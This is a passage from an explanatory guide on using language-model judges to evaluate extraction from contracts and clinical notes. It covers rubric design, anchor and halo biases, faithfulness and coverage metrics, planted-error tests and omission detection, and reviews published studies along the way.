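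### Worked examples and automatic tuning

Examples can convey conventions that are hard to put into a rule. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had models judge whether an assistant's response leaked private information or left out something it should have included. Some of the judges also saw how people had annotated other responses to the same scenario. On 30 items that the authors had labelled themselves, average kappa for leaks rose from 0.45 without annotations to 0.59 with the most annotations, and average kappa for omissions rose from 0.29 to 0.47. The margins of error are wide with only 30 items, but kappa rose with each increase in annotations. Worked examples also helped the judges that Baysan and colleagues used.

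The annotated responses came from the same scenario as the item being judged, so a fixed set of examples for all contracts would probably help less. The best examples are borderline cases, since a judge is unlikely to need help with obvious ones.

An optimiser can also rewrite the prompt automatically by trying variants and keeping those whose judgments best match human labels. *LLM-as-Judge Meets LLM-as-Optimizer* did this for extracting chemical procedures. One model judged the extractions and another refined the judge's prompt, using more than 800 hand-annotated reaction steps. It reported good agreement with expert chemists and less manual work on prompts.

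Optimising a judge's prompt can't supply an ability that the judge lacks. Fox and colleagues used the prompt optimiser GEPA on judges that looked for missing facts in clinical notes. Most runs changed how readily the judge flagged a note but didn't make it better at telling flawed notes from sound ones. The exception was an evolved prompt that changed the procedure by having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note. Fox and colleagues held out 47 consultations for the final test. A held-out set is needed because a tuned prompt may simply fit the quirks of the labels it was tuned on.

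### One call or several, and who does the sums

A rubric's criteria can go to the judge together in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but a single call costs less. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods using the same models, criteria and texts. They made 27 comparisons, across three judges and nine test sets.

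The choice made little difference to accuracy. The two methods were equivalent to within five points in 16 comparisons, seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference. Reading the whole rubric at once raised accuracy by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini on the learner essays, where accuracy had been very low. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long-form answers and Gemini's by 4.5 on assistant replies. Without the essays, the average change was under one point for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 points for DeepSeek, all within the margin of error.

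The savings were smaller than the number of calls would suggest:

| | One criterion per call | Whole rubric per call |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per judge | 5,003 | 1,021 |
| Cost, Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Cost, Gemini | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| Cost, DeepSeek | $4.18 | $3.40 |
| Verdicts lost to failures, DeepSeek | 9 | 26 |

Most of the cost came from the output, and a judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion in either case. A drawback of large calls, shown in the last row, is that one failed reply loses all of its verdicts.

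These texts were short, at most 1,114 words in the graded test sets. With a 40-page contract, most of the cost would come from the input, and judging ten fields in separate calls would mean paying for the contract ten times. Providers charge less for text that several requests share at the beginning, but each request in this study put the criterion before the text, so the discount covered only the fixed instructions. Putting the contract first and the field's rubric after it should avoid much of the extra cost.

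If the criteria have weights, a program should combine the scores. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues scored generated sentences from oil-drilling reports on eight weighted criteria. Matching the main operation counts for 50%, and the last criterion, other details, for 6.25%. They compared a simple prompt, a prompt in which the judge combines the weighted criteria itself, and a version in which an external program combines them. They recommend using the external program.

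The prompt includes an instruction to skip the last criterion if the text mentions no such details. The remaining weights then add up to 93.75%, so a matching operation is worth 53% of the score if the judge rescales them and 50% if it doesn't. A program that calculates the score makes the same choice every time, and it can apply new weights to saved verdicts without calling the judge again. Benzine and colleagues also found that only models with at least 70 billion parameters could keep track of the detailed criteria, and that structured prompts made smaller models less consistent.

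### Source, reference and excerpt

A judge needs to see the document, however good the rubric is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied only what a judge was given to read. One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge did far better with the document than the most expensive did without it, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much.

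Showing the judge a reference can help or harm. Kumar and colleagues tested it on news summaries and on questions with a single correct answer:

| What the judge reads besides the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

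A good summary can include different facts than the reference summary does. When the judge read both the article and the reference summary, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone, apparently because it treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. The judge can't make that mistake when a question has only one answer. But the score in the right-hand column is high partly just because a correct answer repeats the reference.

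Most contract fields resemble the single-answer questions, so the judge should get the reference if there is one. A field such as "summary of obligations" resembles the news summaries, so the judge should work from the contract, and anyone who adds a reference should check that it doesn't cause false alarms.

The judge may not need the whole document. In a test on 166 answers to questions about retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. An excerpt therefore works for checking a value that is in the record, but not for checking a null, because the missing value may be in the omitted text.

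Two instructions reduced false alarms in the same test. Listing what counts as an error gave the largest reduction, 3.59 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint lowered false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, but also reduced errors found by half a point. The citations are useful in any case, since a reviewer can go straight to the sentence.

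Giving the judge the wrong document is worse than giving it none. Kumar and colleagues found 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with the source of a different item. A pipeline that mixes up two contracts will therefore produce many confident but false complaints, so a program should check that the document's identifier matches the record's before it calls the judge.

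### When the judge sees the system's decision

A judge of extraction has to see the extracted value, which may sway its verdict. Ravideshik and Kejriwal studied this in entity alignment, the task of deciding whether entries in two knowledge graphs (databases of things and their relations) refer to the same thing. A system decides "match" or "non-match", and a judge scores how well the evidence supports that decision, from 0 to 10. The researchers tested two alignment systems and a reduced version of each on three pairs of graphs, one of them biomedical. The judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, with 500 decisions in each condition.

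With the decision visible, AUROC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. Here AUROC presumably measures how well the scores rank correct decisions above incorrect ones, so 0.12 would mean the ranking was almost reversed. A long prompt with eight reasoning steps, which told the judge to rely only on the evidence, did not solve the problem. Ravideshik and Kejriwal call this anchor bias, meaning that the judge justifies the decision it is shown instead of checking it. In a third condition, they hid the decision and asked the model whether the two entries matched. AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00 for one system on the two general-purpose pairs of graphs, and 0.93 to 0.95 for the other on the biomedical pair.

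The low figures may result from how they were calculated. The 250 "non-match" decisions in each condition concerned entries paired at random, so nearly all of them were correct. Most of the 250 "match" decisions were probably correct too, since the main system's first choice was right for 81% of entries on one pair of graphs. About 450 of the 500 decisions there should count as correct, but the published precision and recall for GPT-4o mini are consistent with at most about 255. The recall figures are also all multiples of 1/250. The calculation seems to have treated "match" decisions, rather than correct decisions, as the positive class. If so, a low AUROC means only that "non-match" decisions got higher scores, which is appropriate because more of them were correct. The judges also agreed well with human scores on 102 pairs that both authors scored by hand, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.87 across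 the three prompts.

In the second experiment, which doesn't depend on that calculation, Ravideshik and Kejriwal flipped only the label, from "match" to "non-match" or the reverse, and kept all the evidence the same. With the long prompt, the score moved by more than 2 points in 53 to 99% of pairs, most often for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model.

Much of this movement is proper. The judge's task is to score the decision, so if a correct "match" deserves a 9, the same pair labelled "non-match" deserves something like a 1. An ideal judge would move on every pair, and the 99% may be a sign of competence. The direction of the movement says more:

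| The two entries | Original decision | Flipped decision | A sound judge's score | Moves toward the new label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same thing | match (right) | non-match (wrong) | falls | yes |
| Different things | non-match (right) | match (wrong) | falls | no |

In this count, a score follows the label if it falls when the label changes from "match" to "non-match", or rises when the label changes the other way. With equal numbers of both changes, a sound judge follows the label about half the time. The rates were 17 to 65% with the long prompt. With a short prompt, they reached 70 to 80% for one system on graphs with nearly identical names, which is the study's best evidence of anchoring. Elsewhere the study shows that scores depend strongly on the label, as Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge, but not that this dependence is a bias.

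The third condition doesn't show how well a judge would do without the bias either, because it is a different task. The model is asked whether two entries match, so it makes its own prediction instead of assessing a decision. The prompt changed along with the label, and the random pairs were easy to tell apart. Even so, hiding the label didn't always work. For one system on the graphs with near-identical names, GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 and GPT-4o scored 0.47.

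For the contract, the equivalent is to have a second model read the annual fee without seeing "EUR 84,000" and have a program compare the two answers. This removes the anchor, but the second reading is also an extraction, with errors of its own, and the two models may make the same mistake. On the graded test sets, Rao and Callison-Burch found that their language-model judges repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by Jev, a classifier-like model of a different design. If the errors had been independent, the judges would have repeated about 50%.

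### Leaving out confidence and rationale

An extractor can also return a confidence, such as 99%, and a rationale, such as "the fee is stated in clause 7". Ravideshik and Kejriwal didn't test either, so what follows is inference. The judge needs to see the value to score it, but it doesn't need the confidence, which contains no information about the contract. The judge's score can reasonably depend to some extent on a decision it sees, but showing it the confidence shouldn't change the score at all.

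Showing the judge the model's reported confidence would also bias any later comparison between that confidence and the judge's scores. If the judge tends to accept values marked 99%, reported confidence will appear to predict quality when it has only influenced the scoring. Anyone who wants to combine the two signals, or test one against the other, should therefore keep the confidence out of the judge's prompt.

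A rationale is harder to separate from evidence. A reference such as "clause 7" is useful because a program can fetch the clause and pass its text to the judge. The extractor's argument that clause 7 sets the annual fee is best left out, because it gives the judge a ready-made reason to agree. A team can test whether reported confidence sways the judge by having it judge the same hundred values with no confidence shown, with 50% and with 99%, and counting the verdicts that change.

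### A rubric for the supplier field

A first attempt at a prompt for the supplier often looks like this:

> You are an expert contract reviewer. Rate the extracted supplier from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. The extractor was 97% confident. Explain your score.

It doesn't define "supplier" or any of the ten levels, and it combines two criteria in one number. The judge has neither the contract nor the reference, only the extractor's confidence. "Acme Holdings" might get a 7 for a name that is mostly right, although it is a different company. The repaired version asks one question and describes each answer:

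> **Field.** The supplier is the legal entity that undertakes to deliver the goods or services under this contract.  
> **Material.** You will see the extracted value, the reference value, and the numbered sentences of the contract that name the parties.  
> **Question.** Do the extracted value and the reference value name the same legal entity?  
> **PASS.** They name the same entity. Ignore capitals, punctuation and abbreviations of the same legal form, such as "Ltd" for "Limited". Accept a short name if a numbered sentence defines it as that entity.  
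> **FAIL.** They name different entities. A parent, subsidiary or sister company is a different entity, and so is the customer.  
> **UNCLEAR.** The numbered sentences don't show whether the names belong to the same entity, or they contradict the reference value.  
> **Examples.** "Delta Foods Ltd" for "Delta Foods Limited": PASS. "Delta Foods Holdings Ltd" for "Delta Foods Limited": FAIL. "Delta" for "Delta Foods Limited", with no sentence that defines "Delta": UNCLEAR.  
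> **Answer.** Give one of the three labels and the number of the sentence that decides it.

The examples use an invented company because "Acme Corp." is one of the values to be judged. The judge can answer UNCLEAR instead of guessing, and a person then reviews the case and may find that the reference is wrong. The judge never sees a null because a program has already compared the states. The program also counts the labels.

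Before using the prompt, a team can run the reversal test on 20 pairs of names with known answers. The judge labels each pair twice, once with the prompt as written and once with the question changed to "Do they name different legal entities?" and the descriptions of PASS and FAIL swapped. Every label should flip. If many don't, the judge isn't following the rubric, and further work on the rubric's wording would be wasted.

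## Scoring faithfulness and coverage separately

The supplier prompt produces one verdict on one value. Scoring a whole record means adding up such verdicts, and it takes two ratios, because the values an extractor returned and the values it should have returned are different lists:

faithfulness = extracted values that the document supports / all extracted values

coverage = required values that the extractor returned / all required values

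A required value is one that the schema has a field for and the document contains. For the contract record, faithfulness is scored out of seven and coverage out of eight. The late-payment field is correctly empty, so it counts toward neither score.

To score faithfulness, the judge takes each value in the record and looks for support in the contract. To score coverage, it takes each required value from the contract or the reference and looks for it in the record. Judges tend to be worse at scoring coverage, since an omission leaves nothing in the record to check.

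### Wrong values and empty records

The wrong fee lowers faithfulness to 5/7, the same as precision. Its effect on coverage depends on what "returned" means. Strict coverage requires the right fee and equals recall, 5/8. Under lenient coverage, any fee counts, so the score is 6/8.

Strict coverage counts a wrong value as missing, which suits anyone who will use the data, because a payment system with the wrong fee still lacks the right one. Lenient coverage is better for finding out what went wrong because it counts each error only once, so low faithfulness points to wrong values and low coverage points to missing ones. But an extractor could get full lenient coverage by filling every field with nonsense, so the figure means little without the faithfulness score.

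An empty record has a coverage of 0/8, but its faithfulness is 0/0, which is undefined. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored short biographies written by language models and left refusals out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, so its score of 58.3% describes only the requests it answered. Under the same rule, an extractor would raise its average faithfulness by returning empty records for difficult contracts.

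Suppose a second contract also has eight required values and the extractor returns nothing for it. Average faithfulness over the two contracts is 71% if the empty record is left out and 86% if it counts as 100%. Coverage is 5 out of 16, or 31%, either way. Anyone who publishes a faithfulness score should therefore also give the number of empty records.

### Metrics built on atomic facts

Both ratios come largely from research on free text, where evaluators have no schema and must first decide what to count. Min and colleagues counted atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A sentence is too large a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score is the share of atomic facts that a chosen source supports, in this case Wikipedia:

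FActScore of a text = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

This measures faithfulness. Min and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. They also assume that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions, which often fail for contracts. A wrong fee usually matters more than a wrong governing law, and if an amendment changes the fee, the document supports both the old figure and the new one.

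*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ratio for answers based on retrieved passages. A model splits the answer into statements and judges, yes or no, whether the passages support each one. In picking the more faithful of two answers, this method agreed with people 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. The test was fairly easy, since ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the passage. The paper's other score for answers, answer relevance, ignores whether the answer is true and penalises both gaps and padding, so it doesn't measure coverage alone. It agreed with people less often, 78% of the time.

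Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, separated the parts. They score summaries against a list of key facts and calculate three ratios. In their example, a summary has three sentences and the list has four key facts:

| Ratio | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Sentences with no factual error | 1/3 |
| Completeness | Key facts that the summary contains | 3/4 |
| Conciseness | Sentences that match a key fact | 2/3 |

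Two sentences match key facts but only one is free of errors, so at least one sentence with an error counted toward completeness. A summary can therefore get credit for the facts in a sentence and lose credit for an error in the same sentence.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, applied a similar split to a task closer to structured extraction. They compared four methods of extracting verifiable claims from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot, including their own, Claimify. To measure coverage, they first had a model break each sentence into elements and mark the verifiable ones. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good method returns the numbers, which are verifiable, and leaves out "iconic", which isn't.

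| Method | Claims the source supports | Verifiable elements covered | Covered elements that are verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% |

VeriScore ranks first on faithfulness and last on coverage, and DnD is the reverse. VeriScore and Claimify look equally good on faithfulness alone, but VeriScore missed nearly half of what it should have found. GPT-4o did both the extraction and the judging, but Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples by hand. They agreed with 75 of 80 faithfulness verdicts and with 97% of the coverage labels in 80 sentences.

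All of these scores depend on how finely the evaluator divides the text. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no natural place to stop splitting, since a claim about a ban in California also implies that California exists. The current version of the Ragas toolkit lets users set how finely to split. Ragas' *Factual Correctness* gives the example of a sentence about Einstein that can count as one claim or three. The invented renewal in the contract record, "automatic, 12 months", could count as one value or two, which would make faithfulness 5/7 or 5/8. A schema mostly settles this, because each field is one unit, but free-text fields and lists still need a written rule.

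### Supported values in the wrong place

An extractor can score 100% on both ratios and still return a useless record. If the schema has a list of fees, the extractor can fill it with every amount in the contract. Coverage is complete because the list includes all the fees, and every value has support because it appears in the contract. Neither ratio measures relevance, which is whether a value belongs to the party, event or field that the schema specifies.

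Relevance also matters for single values. If the contract's opening page says that it replaces an older agreement with an annual fee of EUR 84,000, an extractor that reports this as the contract's fee has copied the amount correctly but from the wrong agreement. A judge should say yes when asked whether the contract contains this amount, but no when asked whether it is the annual fee under the contract. An extractor can also list a mother's diabetes among the patient's own diagnoses. In threat reports, attacks mentioned only as background account for most false positives.

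A separate ratio keeps this error apart from invention:

relevance = supported values that belong where the record puts them / all supported values

With the older agreement in the contract, faithfulness is 6/7 and relevance is 5/6. Their product is 5/7, the precision that a comparison with the reference would give. Precision therefore shows how many values are bad, but not whether the extractor invents values or confuses them. A clearer field description may fix the confusion but is unlikely to do much about invented values.

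In the biographies, annotators marked 14.8% of PerplexityAI's output as irrelevant and 11.1% as unsupported. Irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator, so PerplexityAI scored 71.5% rather than about 85%. Much of the apparent inaccuracy came from PerplexityAI, a search-based system, copying results that had little to do with the person.

A judge can't assess relevance from the extracted value alone. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a building architect named John Miller, and the claim would pass on evidence about the wrong man. They also tested claims as extracted and with the missing context added. In 7 to 10% of cases, both versions had support, but the evidence for the shorter claim didn't support the fuller one. Not all of these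 cases involve the wrong person, since the evidence may only lack a detail. To judge an extracted fee, the judge needs at least the field's description and the sentences around the figure.

### Halo

Separate scores are useful only if the judge makes separate judgments. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) reports some evidence that a judge can do this. In a competition to write clinical notes from recorded consultations, a Gemma judge gave two leading systems nearly the same scores for faithfulness (4.80 and 4.81 out of 5) but different scores for coverage (4.50 and 4.32).

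Scoring both criteria together risks a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression influences each score. For example, a judge that notices the invented renewal clause might also lower the record's coverage score, even though adding the clause didn't remove any information. Researchers have described this effect in human raters for a century, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite it as their reason for judging one criterion at a time.

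Faithfulness and coverage scores would rise and fall together even with a perfect judge, so a correlation between them doesn't show that the judge is confusing the two. A badly scanned contract causes both inventions and omissions. Under strict coverage, a wrong value with no support in the document also lowers both scores by definition. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that GPT-3.5's scores for four qualities of a summary correlated more strongly with one another than human scores did. This may mean that GPT-3.5 confused the qualities, but human scores may also contain more random error, which weakens correlations.

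In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to remove the part of the correlation between a judge's scores on different skills that real quality explains. Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on the exam's five skills. The raw correlations between a judge's five scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers tend to do well on all five skills. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The remaining correlation between a judge's errors on different skills, called residual halo, averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges.

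Whether that is a lot depends on how people do, and here the answer changed with the method:

| Essays and method | Residual halo, judges | Residual halo, trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Brazilian essays, people on two sets of US essays, modelled separately | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| First US set, modelled together | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
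| Second US set, modelled together | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The separate comparison suggested that judges had more halo than people, but on the same essays, no judge had more than the worse of the two human raters. The human figures rose sharply in the joint model although the raters' scores were the same, probably because that model estimates an essay's quality mainly from the judges' scores. When a person likes an essay more than the judges do, all of that person's scores then look too high together, which raises that person's halo figure. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges have more halo than people, and warns that halo figures from studies with different essays or statistical models can't be compared. A residual halo of 0.26 on essays therefore can't be used to estimate the halo of a judge of contracts.

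In a later test of six cheaper judges on 125 essays, scoring each skill in a separate call reduced median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16. Rao and Callison-Burch found that separate calls made little difference to accuracy, but both results can hold because a judge can make as many errors as before while its errors on different skills become less alike. Separate calls also prevent a verdict on one criterion from shifting with the other criteria in the same call, a problem described in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Scoring extraction this way takes at least one call for faithfulness and another for coverage.

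### A crossed test with planted errors

A tester can avoid the problem with correlations by planting errors in records, because the tester then knows which scores should change and by how much. The test measures every kind of score for each kind of error, and halo appears as a change in a score that should have stayed the same.

The starting record has to be fully correct. Deleting the governing law from the original contract record would lower coverage from 5/8 to 4/8, but it would also lower faithfulness from 5/7 to 4/6, simply because the bad values become a larger share of what remains. In a record with all eight required values right, a deletion leaves faithfulness at 100%. These are the scores a perfect judge would produce, with strict coverage and the older agreement's fee mentioned in the contract:

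| Edit to the correct record | Faithfulness | Relevance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Add an invented interest rate of 8% | **8/9** | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Delete the notice period | 7/7 | 7/7 | **7/8** |
| Change the fee to EUR 58,000, which isn't in the contract | **7/8** | 7/7 | **7/8** |
| Change the fee to the older agreement's EUR 84,000 | 8/8 | **7/8** | **7/8** |
| Write "two years" for "24 months" | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |

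The invented rate and the deleted notice period are the main test. If the invention lowers coverage, or the deletion lowers faithfulness, one impression is affecting both of the judge's scores. If coverage is scored leniently, the two wrong fees would leave it at 8/8. The last row is a control, since a judge that marks down "two years" is penalizing wording.

Hu and colleagues built a test of this kind for summaries and other generated text, with 18 edits that each target one criterion. In one example, an edit deletes a sentence saying that Josh plans to call Brian after work, and another adds an invented time for the call, "around 6 PM". They found that judges, including GPT-4, confused the criteria with one another.

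A judge can also appear free of halo because none of its scores respond to flaws. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) damaged the contribution, soundness or presentation of research papers and recorded how a model's review scores changed. No average score changed by more than 0.07 points, even on the ten-point overall rating. Damage to soundness rightly left the presentation score almost unchanged, but it also left the soundness score almost unchanged. A tester should therefore check that the score for the damaged aspect falls before checking that the others stay the same.

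Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both requirements for seven judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only style, format or word order. Others made the claim broader or more certain, for example by removing a hedge. Three people independently decided which edits made a claim stronger, and the test used 96 neutral edits and 246 meaning-changing ones. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of neutral edits.

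On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of neutral edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of those edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9%. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still miss most of the changes it should detect. Judges caught removed hedges least often, at 21%. The nearest equivalent in a contract might be dropping "at least" from "at least 90 days".

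These rates probably don't carry over to extraction. The study tested a single criterion, so it provides no evidence about halo, and an invented interest rate is a much more obvious error than a missing hedge. All seven judges were also small or low-priced models. The need for both kinds of edit does carry over. Hu and colleagues and *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) had already tested whether judges respond to changes that matter, although Chen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had. *Finding Blind Spots* also used edits that should leave the score unchanged. Its judges sometimes mentioned a planted error in their explanation but didn't lower the score. A verdict on each value leaves less room for this than an overall rating.

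People need to check planted errors. Chen and colleagues had to drop two of their five kinds of neutral edit because the annotators couldn't agree that the edits were neutral. Some of the model-generated padding, such as "as is well known", made a new claim. For the contract, someone should confirm that the invented interest rate isn't in an annex.

Controlling for wording matters just as much. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) changed a fact in a source and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to a fixed summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. With one replacement for each fact, the drop separated complete summaries from incomplete ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.78. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62 after they subtracted the effect of merely rewording the source, because much of the apparent sensitivity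 to the fact was sensitivity to wording.

### When a combined score is acceptable

Some uses, such as ranking many extractors or training one, need a single number. Olev and Alumäe trained their note-writing models with an F1 score for medical concepts as the reward. Rewarding recall alone would have encouraged the models to list every plausible condition. With F1, precision stayed above recall (0.59 and 0.54 for the larger model), and the notes were about as long as those of competing systems. F1 worked here because precision was measured against a reference, so both irrelevant and invented concepts lowered it.

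F1 is also defensible when an omission and a bad value cost about the same, but it hides which of the two an extractor produces. By default, Ragas gives an answer 0.67 if it contains one of two reference facts and nothing else. The answer is entirely correct, but the score doesn't show that. Three quite different records of the contract would get the same 67%:

| Record | Right | Wrong or invented | Omitted | Faithfulness | Coverage | F1 | F0.5 | F2 |
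|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Original | 5 | 2 | 2 | 71% | 62.5% | 67% | 69% | 64% |
| Every field filled | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 75% | 67% | 62.5% | 71% |

The cautious record leaves a person four blanks to fill in. The full record has no blanks, but four of its ten values are bad and nothing marks them. The last two columns use a weighted version of F1:

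Fβ = (1 + β²) × faithfulness × coverage / (β² × faithfulness + coverage)

A β of 0.5 gives more weight to faithfulness and a β of 2 gives more to coverage, and changing from one to the other reverses the ranking. The score is therefore meaningful only after someone has decided how serious each kind of error is. F1 weights the two equally by default.

Chen and colleagues argue that no single number computed from their two measures can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. A judge that never changes its verdict and a judge that always changes it would get the same average. But a harmonic mean gives both of them zero, which separates them from a judge that does reasonably well on both measures. F1 has the same advantage, since an empty record and a record of pure inventions both score zero. For an extractor somewhere in between, F1 has to be reported with the two ratios it combines.

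## Finding what the extraction left out

Coverage is harder to judge than faithfulness because an omission leaves no extracted value to check. For the invented renewal in the contract record, a judge can start from "automatic, 12 months" and look for a clause that supports it. To catch the missing notice period, it has to find the 90-day clause in the contract, match it to a field in the schema, and then check whether the record includes it.

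### Language models and missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of the problem. A model received a text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and had to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 texts were poems, number sequences and code changes. A short program could do this perfectly, but the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged an F1 of only 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on code changes.

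Three of the same models scored about 99.5% at finding lines inserted into poems, but 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding deleted lines. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and probably looked out of place in a poem, so the test may overstate the difference.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, because a gap contains no text to draw on. When they put a "missing line" marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models gained 17 and 22 points. This fits the explanation, but the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. Reasoning helped less, adding 7.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for Claude, and used about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per text.

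Those models date from early 2025, but newer ones have a similar problem with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of the object in each of 452 pictures and asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered no for 39.6 to 70.1% of the edited pictures, compared with 97.6% for people. The cause may be different, since a model may be reporting the parts that such an object normally has.

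### Notes with one known error

In an August 2026 study, Fox and colleagues examined omissions in clinical notes that AI "scribes" draft from recorded consultations, a setting where model judges are used in practice. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54 to 86% of the errors in such notes.

Testing a judge requires notes known to be missing a particular fact. Notes written by clinicians couldn't serve as the answer key. When a model compared 98 of them with their transcripts, it found material discrepancies in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The audit was strict, and the notes in the first collection are brief by design, but scoring a judge against clinicians' notes would still often mark correct answers wrong.

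Fox and colleagues therefore built the key from the transcripts. A model that saw no notes listed the facts each transcript establishes. Three more model calls checked whether the transcript supported each fact, whether the fact mattered, and whether anything had come from outside the transcript. The team also tested this on 30 consultations it had scripted. For the 27 whose fact sheets passed the checks, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed. To produce the clean notes, models then repaired the clinicians' notes to match the fact sheets. Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 still failed the strictest check.

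Each flawed note differs from its clean twin by one error. Deleting a fact was harder than it sounds, because the notes stated 32% of their facts in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. The finished set has 500 pairs, of which 495 were used for evaluation:

| Error in the flawed note | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fact removed completely | 150 |
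| Fact removed, but a fragment of it remains | 86 |
| Main statement removed, but the fact is restated elsewhere | 57 |
| Unsupported statement added | 95 |
| Statement altered | 107 |

### Eight judges and two ways to score them

The study used eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once or eight times with the results combined. All eight judges used the same GPT model with reasoning switched off.

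Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean counterpart, with ties counting as half, so chance performance is 0.5. Single-note detection is the share of flawed notes the judge flags when shown each one alone. It means little without the share of clean notes the judge flags.

A judge can do perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose it gives one consultation's clean note a 9 and the flawed twin an 8, then gives another consultation's clean note a 7 and the flawed twin a 6. It has ordered both pairs correctly, but flagging scores of 8 or below also flags the clean note that got a 7, and flagging only scores of 6 or below misses the flawed note that got an 8. Someone checking real notes never has a clean twin to compare against, so only single-note detection shows whether a judge is usable.

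| Judge checks | Answer | Runs | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Omission notes flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
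| Both | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

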